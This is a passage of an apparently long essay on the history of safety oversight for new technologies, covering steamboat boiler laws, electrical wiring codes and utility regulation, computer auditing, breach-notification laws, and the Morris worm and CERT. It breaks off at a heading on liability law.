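These estimates are imprecise: the reported t-statistics imply 95 percent ranges of about 34 to 81 percent for explosions and 42 to 95 percent for deaths. With age and crowding held constant, the explosion rate was also falling by about 16 percent a year. More crowded boats had more explosions per person-mile. A second model, suited to counts of rare events, also showed a significant drop after 1852.

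A similar dummy for the 1838 law was never significant, and the paper does not report its coefficient. An insignificant result is usually a sign that a law did nothing, and it fits what the Senate committee found about the inspections. The yearly figures leave some room for doubt, though. The rate stayed between 20 and 26 explosions per billion person-miles from 1833 to 1838, dropped to 10 in 1839, and never went above 15 again. The new penalties may have made some crews more careful, or the disasters of 1838 may have done so without any law. A regression that already includes a steep downward trend has little power to distinguish these possibilities.

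### Other explanations for the drop after 1852

The most serious rival explanation is better equipment. Steamboats usually kept their fires burning at landings so they could leave quickly, but the pumps stopped when the main engine did. The water could then fall low enough to expose the boiler metal to the fire and weaken it. The "doctor pump," which could feed the boilers while the boat stood still, came into widespread use shortly before 1852. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, and wrought iron replaced cast iron in the ends of boilers at about the same time.

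Langlois and colleagues checked the timing by moving the start of the law's dummy variable from 1852 to other years. If the new equipment had caused the drop, a dummy starting in 1848 or 1850 might have been significant, but neither was. Dummies starting in 1854 and 1856 were significant, though less strongly than the one for 1852. These later results are consistent with a change in 1852, because the later dummies cover the same years except the first few. The check therefore favors a change close to 1852, but it cannot rule out that pumps spread gradually and happened to reach most boats at about that time.

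The law's effect is also hard to separate in principle from that of the equipment, since the law required gauges and a water supply that worked at landings. Inventors received about 30 patents for steam gauges between 1850 and 1860, and almost none before that. An owner who bought a doctor pump in 1851 did so voluntarily, but one who bought it in 1853 may have been obeying the law.

The data cover only eight years after the law, which is very few for an equation with this many variables. A further test of whether the whole relationship changed after 1851 used nine years of data. The paper reports a test statistic of 5.31, but the figures printed beside it give about 3.9. That still exceeds the threshold of 2.71, so the conclusion holds, but the paper is a first draft from 1994 and its numbers need checking.

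Langlois and colleagues also estimated the explosion rate without the law by projecting the earlier pattern forward. They projected 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles for 1853, when the actual rate was 2.2. For 1860 they projected 3.7, while the actual rate was still 2.2. If the projection is right, the law brought the improvement forward by roughly a decade, and much of it would have come eventually anyway. But the projected rate falls by more than half in seven years, while the actual rate fell only about a fifth between the two periods before the law. If the rate would have fallen more slowly than projected, the law deserves more credit.

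Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have mattered more than regulation. They note that in 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from the Franklin Institute's study in a printing of 10,000 copies. Their suggestion is plausible, but they do not test it, because their equations include no measure of what engineers knew. Publication certainly did not reach everyone. Bernhardt quotes a captain who recalled that on the day the *Knoxville* exploded in December 1850, its engineer had turned down a pamphlet on boiler explosions, saying that he understood his business.

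The evidence supports a real and probably large effect of the 1852 law, though the exact size is uncertain. The first federal law came 22 years after the first deadly explosion in 1816, and the first law with a clear effect came 36 years after it. In the 14 years between the two laws, boiler explosions killed 1,557 people on the western rivers. If a law like that of 1852 had cut those deaths by 42 percent, the bottom of the estimated range, about 650 of those people would have lived. The real number might have been lower, because good pumps and gauges were less common in 1838.

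Lack of knowledge explains only part of this delay. In 1817 the Philadelphia panel had proposed testing boilers, and the failed bill of 1832 dealt with water supply at landings. In 1840 the Senate committee identified the 1838 law's main defects and explained why inspections were not working, but Congress took another twelve years to correct those defects.

### Boilers on land

The federal steamboat laws did not protect people who worked beside boilers in factories. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) describes explosions, inquiries and demands for action that did not lead to a system of state inspection. After a boiler explosion killed 14 people in Bolton, the inquest jury asked for the engineer William Fairbairn's report to be sent to the Home Secretary, hoping that Parliament would take up the subject.

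Private insurers took on much of the inspection work. The Senate committee had complained in 1840 that insurance reduced steamboat owners' risk without reducing the public's. Boiler insurers addressed this by combining insurance with inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which began in Connecticut in 1866, sent its own inspectors to the boilers it covered, and it had a reason to find defects because it would have to pay for an explosion. But owners could go without insurance. The company counted 365 boiler explosions in the United States in 1897.

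Uniform rules came even later. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued a code for testing boilers in 1884, but Design World traces the public demand for binding rules to a 1905 explosion that killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The state had written boiler rules into law by 1908. ASME published the first edition of its general Boiler Code in 1914, 62 years after Congress ordered pressure tests on passenger steamboats.

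## Electricity: from insurers' wiring rules to state and federal regulators

Insurers responded to electricity almost immediately, whereas boiler insurers had started inspecting decades after the first explosions. On October 19, 1881, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurance companies, adopted safety rules for electric wires and lamps. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street generating station in Lower Manhattan opened the following year. Most states did not regulate electric companies until after 1907, and Congress did not regulate their prices and finances until 1935.

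| Oversight | Date | Years from Pearl Street (1882) |
|---|---|---|
| New York insurers' wiring rules | 1881 | 1 year before |
| Massachusetts commission covers electricity | 1887 | 5 |
| Insurers' laboratory tests its first product | 1894 | 12 |
| National Electrical Code | 1897 | 15 |
| Strong commissions in New York and Wisconsin | 1907 | 25 |
| Commissions in 32 states and the District of Columbia | 1915 | 33 |
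| Federal acts on interstate power and holding companies | 1935 | 53 |

Insurers worried about fire, while cities, states and Congress dealt mainly with prices, service and finance. The 53 years before the federal acts therefore don't show that Congress was slower than insurers to respond to the same problem.

### The insurers' wiring rules

In a May 1881 letter, Edison assured the New York board that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire." O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, which quotes the letter, counts at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of that year. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) reports that the Associated Factory Mutual companies, a group of insurers, found electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills they insured, more than a third. The two sources are probably describing the same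 fires.

The New York Board of Fire Underwriters' short *Text of 1881 "Code"* required wires to have 50 percent more conductivity than the lamps needed, to have a double coating of insulation, and to be kept a set distance from other wires and from metal. Arc lamps, which made light by passing current between carbon rods, needed glass globes closed at the bottom to catch sparks. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply to the board with a three-foot sample of the wire and an electrician's certificate of how much current it could carry.

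The board had no power to fine anyone, but its members could charge more for a badly wired building or refuse to insure it. Electric companies soon treated its approval as routine. In May 1883, Edison asked the board for a copy of the form it used to approve a company's wiring (*Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to New York Board of Fire Underwriters*). The National Board of Fire Underwriters had adopted the New York rules in 1882, and Boston's insurers issued similar ones a month later, according to a 1950 account in Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999).

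Insurers could inspect only the work they knew about. In March 1896, William Brophy of Boston told the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules about men who wired buildings for less than a proper job would cost and hid the work from insurers and city inspectors. By then, Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. Morris Mead of Pittsburgh's Bureau of Electricity did not want the rules to depend on "Please, will you," and said that insurers had enough power to enforce them in some places but that others needed city ordinances.

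Fire insurers also had little reason to worry about electric shocks. New York State ordered overhead wires in its largest cities buried in 1884, but electric companies fought the order in court. New York City began cutting the wires down in 1889, after one killed a lineman above a busy street. The federal Bureau of Standards first published rules to protect people working near electrical machines and lines in August 1914, almost 33 years after the insurers' first rules on fire. By then workmen's compensation laws made employers in many states pay for injuries. The timing fits the idea that safety rules arrive sooner when somebody powerful has to pay for the harm, but doesn't prove it.

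### A laboratory to test products

The 1881 rules called for "approved" insulation, so somebody had to decide what to approve. The question became urgent in 1892, when fire insurers considered refusing to cover the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, where builders had run miles of wire close to flammable jute and plaster. The insurers sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston. Underwriters Laboratories' authorized history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), credits his inspections with helping to persuade them to insure the fair.

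Merrill's employers in Boston had turned down his proposal to test equipment before it went on sale, but insurers in Chicago were willing to pay for it. He had two employees and $350 worth of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. He signed his first test report on March 24, 1894, for an asbestos paper sold as fireproof insulation. He found that it resisted fire but could not be considered an electrical insulator. In 1895 his laboratory completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

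The laboratory incorporated as Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. In 1906 it began labeling products that met its standards, and its inspectors visited factories to check that later batches still did. About half of the products submitted passed. By 1923 it was issuing 50 million labels a month, up from 50 million a year in 1915.

Underwriters Laboratories separated financially from the insurers' national board in 1917 and came to rely on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested, much as many auditors depend on the firms they examine. Manufacturers paid whether or not a product passed, which reduced the temptation to approve everything, but a laboratory that failed too many products could still lose customers.

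Underwriters Laboratories also acknowledges that its work, along with that of other fire experts, helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos saved lives in fires, but its dust damaged lungs. Fire insurers paid for burned buildings and not for damaged lungs, so they tested only for the fire danger.

### One code instead of five

By 1896, Earley writes, the United States had five mutually incompatible electrical codes. The industry had tried to prevent this. In August 1890 a committee of the National Electric Light Association, the electric companies' trade body, met representatives of 14 insurance organizations at Cape May, New Jersey. They founded a joint bureau, whose committee wrote rules that insurers widely accepted. But the bureau's president, an insurance man, never called another meeting, and electric companies had no part in later changes to the rules. In 1893 insurers'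 inspectors formed their own association and published another national code.

Rule changes were expensive for electric companies. NELA's president, C. H. Wilmerding, told the 1896 conference that companies like his were often advised to throw out large stocks of material that no longer met the rules. Manufacturers had trouble designing products for a national market. So both groups wanted a common standard for commercial reasons, whatever they thought about safety. Some delegates feared it would be too strict, and one warned that expensive requirements would "stagnate the whole business," as he believed the Board of Trade's rules had done in London.

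The conference brought together insurers, manufacturers, architects, fire engineers, and telegraph and street railway companies. Its committee compared the American codes with English and German ones and sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe. The National Electrical Code appeared in 1897, sixteen years after New York's rules.

The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* had no legal force of its own. Insurers applied it first, and cities and other governments later wrote it into law. The code also gave the laboratory's approvals more weight. Its 1899 edition came with a list of approved fittings and an instruction to wiremen not to use any others, so a manufacturer whose product was not listed could expect to lose sales.

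### City franchises

Electric companies needed permission to run wires along public streets, so city governments had power over them from the beginning. Cities granted this permission through franchises, contracts that also placed obligations on the company. Troesken (2006) found in *Regime Change and Corruption* that gas and electric franchises typically lasted 20 to 50 years and set a maximum price and a minimum level of service.

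The price limits soon became useless because costs fell quickly. Cleveland's 1867 franchise allowed a gas company to charge up to $3 per thousand cubic feet, but within a few years the company was charging only $2. The city could not lower the limit without the company's agreement, because a franchise was a contract. Most state constitutions also prevented cities from setting rates without the legislature's permission.

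Cities could license competitors instead. In 1907 about 45 firms had the legal right to sell electricity in Chicago. But competing utilities often merged after a price war and raised their prices again. A corrupt council could also threaten to license a rival unless a company paid a bribe.

Between 1900 and 1909, ten states passed general laws that let cities set rates on their own once a franchise had expired. This put electric companies at much greater risk, because they had already paid for power stations and wires that they could not move.

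### Why utilities asked for state regulation

Samuel Insull, the head of Chicago Edison and president of NELA, was the best-known advocate of state regulation. On June 7, 1898, he proposed that each company should have exclusive control of its territory and, in return, a public body would set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. He argued that competition "frightens the investor" and makes borrowing expensive. According to *The Origins of Political Electricity* (Bradley, 1996), most of his fellow executives preferred the existing system.

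Many in the industry dropped their opposition to state regulation when city ownership began to look like the alternative. In 1907 a NELA committee under Insull warned that the wastes of competition would lead the public to demand city ownership, and the association accepted state regulation as the lesser evil. The National Civic Federation, which included business, labor and academic members, recommended regulated monopoly the same year. Within months New York replaced its two-year-old gas and electricity commission with a stronger Public Service Commission, and Wisconsin passed a law that other states copied. John Commons, the economist who drafted the Wisconsin law, had worked closely with Insull on the Federation's report.

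Bradley, a critic of regulation, regards this history as opportunism by business and politicians. Insull's speeches show what he wanted whether or not one accepts that interpretation, but they do not show that the public got nothing in return. According to the Cato Institute's account, the Wisconsin law included powers that a company might well have feared. The commission could fix rates, decide whether a new company could enter the market, and control the construction of new capacity and the sale of securities. A city could also end a franchise by buying the utility's assets.

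By 1934, 40 states had commissions with authority over electricity. The exact order of adoption is less certain. New York's date is 1905 or 1907, depending on which version of its commission is counted, and Michigan's is 1919 in Bradley's table but 1909 according to Troesken.

### Why some states acted before others

Economists have used these dates to test who wanted commissions. They usually use a hazard model, which estimates how likely a state without a commission was to create one in a given period and how that likelihood varied with the state's characteristics. Much of the data comes from a federal census of electric companies, taken every five years from 1902 to 1937.

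Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, found that states adopted regulation sooner if they were richer, were short of generating capacity, had electricity in fewer homes, or had a lot of industry or coal mining. The findings on capacity and home electricity suggest that legislators were responding to failures of the old system and to residential customers. The link with industry and mining fits an interest-group explanation, so Knittel's results do not single out one motive.

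Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, focused on what utilities had to lose. Suppose a company owes $100,000 a year on the loans for its power station and spends $60,000 on fuel and wages. If the city cuts rates so that revenue falls from $160,000 to $70,000, the company will keep running the station for a while, because closing it would save $60,000 but lose $70,000. Economists call the income a city could take this way a quasi-rent, and a company that expects to lose it may never build the station.

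Neufeld found that the pattern of adoption fits protecting these investments better than creating monopoly profits. States with more generating capacity per person, and therefore more for a city to seize, tended to act earlier. This is compatible with Knittel's finding about shortages, since a state can have many power stations and still have too few for its demand. In *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, Giberson objects to Neufeld's argument that a state could have protected competing companies from their cities without giving each one a monopoly, and that it is unclear what stopped the state from exploiting the companies itself.

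Evidence on borrowing also supports the view that utilities wanted regulation. Hausman and Neufeld (2002) argue in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation* that executives accepted rate control because they expected a secure territory to reduce their interest costs. Using data on individual companies' bonds from 1910 to 1919, Hausman and Neufeld found that it did reduce those costs, but only slightly.

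### Whether regulation sped up electrification

Oversight can help a technology spread. According to David and Wright, state regulation helped lower real electricity rates around 1914–1917, which gave factory electrification its momentum. Utilities no longer controlled by towns and cities could raise money more easily and build regional networks supplied by large, efficient plants.

The economics of power stations support part of this argument. By 1917 a station could reach the lowest costs only by producing about 200,000 megawatt-hours a year, enough for a third of the people in an average state. A utility of that size would have had to negotiate with dozens of cities under the old system.

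But electricity was getting cheaper before most commissions existed. According to Bradley's figures, the average price per kilowatt-hour fell 14 percent from 1902 to 1907, another 14 percent from 1907 to 1912, and 21 percent from 1912 to 1917. Most other prices rose sharply during the First World War, so the real price of electricity would have fallen even if utilities had not changed their rates. The decline after 1914 is therefore weak evidence of the commissions' effect.

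Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, tested the effect of regulation more directly. The economist Gregg Jarrell had earlier found that prices fell more slowly in states that adopted regulation early. This could mean that utilities had captured their regulators and were charging monopoly prices, or that regulators allowed prices high enough to pay for new power stations. Lyon and Wilson reasoned that investment should fall in the first case and rise in the second.

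They measured investment as the increase in private generating capacity over five years, divided by the capacity at the start. They compared each state before and after regulation, allowing for national trends, urban and industrial growth, and existing capacity. The part of their equation that concerns regulation was:

change in investment rate = 0.029 − 3.763 × growth of urban population

At the average population growth of 0.14 (in logarithms), the estimated effect of state regulation on the growth of private capacity is about −0.5. Private capacity grew by an average of 117 percent every five years in states without state regulation, so regulation would have cut that to roughly 67 percent. Lyon and Wilson calculate that capacity in the average regulated state would have been 75 percent higher in 1937 without regulation. The figure was 195 percent for fast-growing California and only 2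 percent for New Hampshire.

These results point toward capture, but the effect was close to zero in a simpler comparison that did not adjust for lasting differences between states. A single utility also needs less spare capacity than several competitors serving the same city, so lower investment could partly reflect less duplication. Lyon and Wilson found that output also grew more slowly, which counts against this explanation, but Hausman and Neufeld found higher output in the regulated states.

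State regulation may have let utilities both build networks of an efficient size and charge more than they needed to. If so, its net effect on electrification is uncertain, and David and Wright's account is better evidence for letting networks cross city boundaries than for the commissions' control of prices. The threat of city ownership probably restrained prices too. Kitchens and Jaworski (2016), in *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, compared more than 15,000 markets and found little difference between public and private prices in 1935 and almost none in 1940.

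### Why Congress waited until 1935

Congress had little interstate electricity to regulate in 1882, because direct-current stations could serve customers only within about a mile. Alternating current removed that limit in the 1890s, and utilities gradually connected their systems across state lines. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Attleboro* case that Rhode Island could not raise the price of power that a local company sold to a utility in Massachusetts. The decision left such sales without a regulator, because only Congress could regulate them and it had not yet done so.

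Holding companies, which owned shares in utilities across many states, created another gap in oversight. David and Wright credit them with bringing in the capital for regional networks. But a state commission could examine a local utility's accounts much more easily than those of a parent company elsewhere. The resulting losses fell on scattered customers and shareholders, who had less reason to organize than a fire insurer facing a large claim. This changed when Insull's holding companies collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors. Democrats won the presidency and large majorities in both houses of Congress that November.

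The Public Utility Act followed in August 1935, despite strong industry opposition. One part, the Public Utility Holding Company Act, gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power to simplify and break up holding companies. Another gave the Federal Power Commission, which had licensed hydroelectric dams since 1920, authority over interstate transmission and wholesale rates. The act came 53 years after Pearl Street opened but only eight years after the *Attleboro* decision.

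Britain had a national electricity law almost from the start. Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act in 1882, and a society of electrical engineers published fire safety rules the same year. The Act allowed local authorities to buy out private companies after 21 years on terms that investors considered poor, which exposed them to a risk similar to the one Neufeld describes in American cities. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. Historians disagree about how much the Act slowed electrification, since Britain also had cheap gas. But the system it set up suited stations that served a single town, and Britain ended up with many small, separate networks. In 1926, 44 years after the Act, Parliament created the Central Electricity Board to connect them through a national grid.

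## Computers: how auditing, data-breach law and security response developed

Fire insurers wrote wiring rules before Edison's Pearl Street station opened because they knew what electrical fires could cost them. Early business computers mainly threatened the accuracy of records, so nobody had as strong a reason to inspect them. A business first installed a computer in 1954, but American accountants did not issue an official standard on auditing computer systems until 1974, and the first state law requiring firms to tell people about stolen data did not take effect until 2003. But when a program disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet in November 1988, the US government agreed within two weeks to set up an emergency team.

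### Why paper-based audits stopped working

An auditor of a company's accounts samples its records and examines its internal control, the arrangements that prevent or catch mistakes and theft. In a paper system, much of this control came from dividing the work among several people who could notice each other's errors. Davis (1968), in *Auditing & EDP*, a book for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), explains what changed when computers took over. (EDP stands for electronic data processing.)

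If a product was missing from the price list, a computer might bill the customer $0 unless a programmer had anticipated the problem, whereas a clerk would normally stop and ask. Computers also gave a few people control over work that many had done. Davis describes a programmer at a company that processed a bank's records who changed a program to leave his own account off the list of overdrawn accounts, then overdrew the account. The fraud was discovered only because the computer broke down and someone had to prepare the list by hand.

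Auditors were used to following a transaction on paper from the original document to the final accounts, but companies now kept some records only on punched cards, magnetic tape or disks. Some auditors responded by "auditing around the computer," which meant comparing the input documents with the printouts. This could work for a simple system, but it would probably miss a change that affected a single account, like the bank programmer's, unless that account was in the sample.

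Few auditors had studied computers during their training. The AICPA appointed a task force on the problem in March 1966, twelve years after the first business installation. The twelve-year gap overstates the profession's delay, because more than half of the computers in use in mid-1967 were less than about three years old. The task force's book offered guidance but was not an official standard.

### What an auditor of a computer system tests

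Davis divided the controls into two groups. General controls apply to the whole computer department and cover who may write programs, who may run them, who approves changes, and whether the company can recover lost files. Application controls apply to one job, such as payroll or billing, and cover the data going in, the processing, and the results.

The auditor finds out which controls are supposed to exist and then checks that they work. This includes reading the machine-room log, looking for evidence that someone approved each program change, and checking control totals. If customers owed $500,000 yesterday and today's transactions add $20,000, the updated file should total $520,000. If it totals $519,400, the computer has lost or mishandled data.

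Auditors can also run invented transactions through the company's program. To test a payroll program, the auditor might enter one employee who worked 40 hours in a week, one who worked 400, and one whose employee number does not exist. A sound program should pay the first and reject the others. The auditor must also confirm that the company really uses this program, since a dishonest company could supply a clean copy for the test. Auditors can instead reprocess real transactions under their own control, or use a program to search the company's files for unusual entries.

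A program can pass all these tests and still process sales to customers who do not exist, so auditors also need evidence from outside the company, such as letters from customers confirming what they owe.

### The Equity Funding fraud

The Equity Funding Corporation of America sold a package of mutual fund shares and life insurance. A customer might buy $1,000 of shares, borrow $400 against them and use the loan to pay the first insurance premium. From about 1964, employees inflated the company's profits by recording loans and commissions that did not exist.

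In 1969 they also began inventing insurance policies and passing them on to other insurers, known as reinsurers. For every $100 of first-year premiums, the reinsurers paid Equity Funding about $80 in cash. The next year, Equity Funding had to pay them the renewal premiums for its imaginary customers, so it invented more policies to raise the money. The press questioned the accounts in March 1973, and the company filed for bankruptcy in April. According to the AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on its books at the end of 1972 was fictitious.

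Much of the publicity called this a computer fraud. The AICPA's committee preferred "computer-assisted fraud," because employees had prepared the main false entries by hand and used the computer to create supporting records. For the 1972 audit, they had the computer list genuine loans over and over until the total matched the false accounts. The list left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each loan number, which hid the repetition. They also used the computer to rewrite a year of records so that the invented policies were spread across the months. People from outside the computer department, whom the company allowed to use its machines and files, did much of this work. Davis had recommended separating these duties five years earlier.

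The committee concluded that customary audit procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of finding the fraud, and that auditors did not need computer skills to find it. It recommended no new standards for computer records. The institute was judging its own profession, and in May 1975 a jury had convicted three accountants involved with Equity Funding.

Some of the evidence supports the committee. The auditors should have questioned a loan list without names, whatever machine had printed it. They also forgot at first to mail a request for a bank to confirm that it held $24 million of bonds. The request eventually went to a fake bank office that Equity Funding had rented in Chicago, where one of the company's officers apparently signed it. Computer training would not have prevented these mistakes. But the committee also wanted auditors to control the preparation of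 the loan list, and it accepted that those who relied on a client's programs would need the technical training to check them.

### From a professional association to a legal duty

Computer auditors had organized before the Equity Funding fraud came to light. Seven people incorporated the Electronic Data Processing Auditors Association in October 1969 after informal dinners in Los Angeles, according to the association, now called ISACA. The AICPA published its official standard, *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control*, in 1974, a year after Equity Funding collapsed and a year before the committee reported. The scandal may have sped up the standard, but the profession had been working on the subject since 1966.

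Finding people to do the work took longer. In 1977, EDP Analyzer, a computing newsletter, complained that companies' internal auditors still tended to audit around the computer. *A Practical Guide to EDP Auditing* (1982) said experienced computer auditors were scarce and few colleges offered extensive courses. In *Effects of computer processing on the examination of financial statements* (1984), the AICPA added advice on when an auditor might need a specialist.

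Auditors also needed agreed criteria for good internal control. In 1995, the AICPA proposed writing a general framework, *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, into its standards. In April 2001, the AICPA issued another standard on information technology. The Journal of Accountancy observed that few companies by then could do their financial reporting without computers.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then required the managers of each public company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting every year and publish their conclusion. The PCAOB, the audit regulator that the Act created, sets the standards that outside auditors follow when they report on that assessment. Many of these controls are in computer systems. The Act came 48 years after the first business computer, but Congress was responding to accounting scandals such as Enron's, so the 48-year gap is weak evidence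 of how fast Congress reacts to computers.

These audits concern financial reporting. A company could pass one and still lose its customers' personal data.

### How breach-notification laws spread

People whose data is stolen from a company may never learn where the thief got it, and the company has little reason to tell them. California's breach-notification law, in force from 2003, required companies and state agencies to notify the people affected. Joe Simitian, one of the legislators who introduced it, credited its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures."

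The other states' laws were similar. They typically applied when an unauthorized person obtained someone's name together with information such as a driver's license or credit card number. At least 25 states required notice whenever someone had probably obtained such data, while others required it only if harm was likely. The maximum fine was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida. The applicable law depended on where the customer lived, so a retailer in Oregon had to notify its Californian customers even when Oregon had no law of its own.

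Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) studied the effect of state disclosure laws in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* A working version of the paper gives the states' adoption dates up to 2009, and *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* dates the last adoptions to 2018.

| Year | States added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 | 1 |
| 2005 | 8 | 9 |
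| 2006 | 19 | 28 |
| 2007 | 8 | 36 |
| 2008 | 6 | 42 |
| 2009 | 3 | 45 |
| 2010–2018 | 5 | 50 |

In the 41 states with full records, bills took a median of nine months from filing to taking effect, though this may leave out earlier bills that failed. States with more identity theft did not act sooner. Romanosky and colleagues point instead to legislators' habit of copying other states, since a bill is easier to defend when it is already law elsewhere.

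The Federal Trade Commission began collecting identity-theft complaints in November 1999, which roughly dates official recognition of the problem. California's data-breach law took effect less than four years after that date, but the last states took about 19 years from then to enact theirs.

### Whether the laws reduced identity theft

A notification law could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who receive a notice can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit reports, and companies can improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices.

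Romanosky and colleagues tested the combined effect with complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states. They divided 2002–2009 into 16 half-year periods, which gave 800 observations, and estimated this equation:

log(identity thefts) = state effect + period effect + *b* × law + other factors

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the period effect removes national trends. The law variable is a 0-or-1 dummy, like the one in the steamboat study. The other factors include income, unemployment and reports of other kinds of fraud. After these adjustments, *b* measures how identity theft changed in states that had adopted a law compared with those that had not.

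In the working version, the estimate of *b* is -0.057, a fall of about 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent range of 1.7 to 9.8 percent. In an average year, with about 239,000 complaints, that would mean roughly 13,600 fewer. The published estimate is slightly larger, at 6.1 percent.

The result is fairly fragile. When Romanosky and colleagues used the number of thefts per 100,000 people instead of its logarithm, the fall was about 4 percent and only marginally significant. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. When they estimated the effect by time since adoption, it appeared after about a year but was not significant from 18 months on.

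The paper's abstract describes a reduction in identity theft caused by data breaches, but the complaints cover every kind of identity theft, including theft that began with a stolen wallet. If breaches caused 30 percent of all cases, and the laws affected only those, a 5.7 percent fall in the total would require a 19 percent fall in cases caused by breaches. That would be a large effect, given how many people ignored the notices. In one survey, 44 percent of identity-theft victims had ignored breach notices. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people affected accepted free credit monitoring. Either companies improved their security substantially, or the estimate is too high.

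Later research suggests that the details of the laws matter. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari 2024) found that a basic duty to inform consumers had only a small effect. Requiring companies to notify state regulators as well reduced identity-theft reports by about 10 percent, perhaps because officials can follow up on notices that consumers would throw away. Laws that covered low-risk breaches raised reports by about 4 percent. The study used a synthetic control method, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before it had the law.

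*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. But notification laws also reveal breaches that companies would have kept quiet, which could hide a real improvement. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the laws' effectiveness as far from settled.

### The Morris worm and the emergency response team

On the evening of November 2, 1988, a program began copying itself across the internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. Robert Morris, a graduate student, had written it, and it became known as the Morris worm. It spread by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common software, and it slowed the computers it infected. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines was extrapolated from an estimate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved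 Internet Management* (1989) cites a Harvard researcher who thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

University programmers analyzed the worm and posted repairs, and most sites were clear of it within two days. The programmers had trouble reaching each other because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, which is in the same city.

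On November 8, more than 75 researchers and officials met to review the attack, and they recommended a permanent coordination center. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) includes their conclusion that an "old boy network" of computer scientists had stopped the worm and that government staff had not. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) recounts what happened next. On November 14 a senior official at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the network's forerunner, ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They agreed to start the center there. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on December 6, and the team received its first emergency call that night. (One copy of the announcement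 by DARPA (1988) has the date December 13.)

CERT could start quickly because almost everything it needed already existed. DARPA was already sponsoring the institute and could pay for the team from its own funds. The center had a staff of five, and more than 100 specialists agreed to be on call. Many of the network's users knew each other. In a June notice, DeHart (1989) described CERT's mission as supplementing the ways "informally organized experts" already dealt with emergencies. CERT also needed no statute, because it could only make recommendations.

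CERT could not order software vendors to fix flaws, and vendors faced little risk of liability for defective software. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly not supplied repairs for the flaws it had used. In November and December, intruders broke into several sites through a different flaw, which the University of California, Berkeley, had repaired in its own software in October. Some machines at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory were still exposed because their vendor had not issued a repair.

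In June 1989, GAO was still recommending the creation of a group to set security policy for the whole internet. Criminal law was also uncertain, because the computer fraud act Congress passed in 1986 did not define "access" or make clear whether slowing a computer down counted as preventing its authorized use.

### What each institution had to build

| | Computer auditing | Breach notification | Emergency response |
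|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Scarce in 1968 and still scarce in 1982 | Lawmakers could copy another state's bill | University experts already had them |
| Law | Audits already existed; a duty to assess controls came in 2002 | A new statute in each state | None |
| Money | Mostly from the companies audited | From the companies that lost data | From DARPA |
| Agreed criteria | Official standard in 1974, with later additions | Each state defined a breach and when to report it | Few, because CERT only gave advice |

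Skills seem to have developed most slowly. The AICPA could publish a standard, but auditors then had to learn about computers while the number of computers kept growing. A state could pass a breach-notification law within months of a bill being filed, but covering the whole country took 15 years because each legislature had to act separately.

CERT's speed also depended heavily on the kind of harm. The worm disrupted work within hours, and its victims included the people who could repair the software and the agency that could pay for a response. Identity-theft victims were scattered and often did not know which company had lost their data. Equity Funding's investors did not know for years that they were losing anything.

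The comparison also depends on the starting date. If the November 14 agreement counts as CERT's founding, CERT came less than two weeks after the worm but 19 years after DARPA's first network began operating in 1969. Those 19 years are close to the 20 years between the first business computer and AICPA's standard.

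## Liability law: factory accidents, cars, software and AI

Judges change liability law one lawsuit at a time. An injured person sues, the losing side appeals, and a higher court states a rule that lower courts in the same state must follow. Because American injury law is mostly state law, courts in other states can adopt the rule or ignore it, and a new rule can take decades to spread across the country.

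The process can stall at any point. Many victims never sue, as happened under the liability clause of the 1838 steamboat act. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, so the law usually changes on appeal, and a case that settles produces no appeal ruling. A company that expects to lose an important appeal can pay the victim a generous settlement, which leaves the old rule in place for everyone else.

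### Factory accidents and workers' compensation

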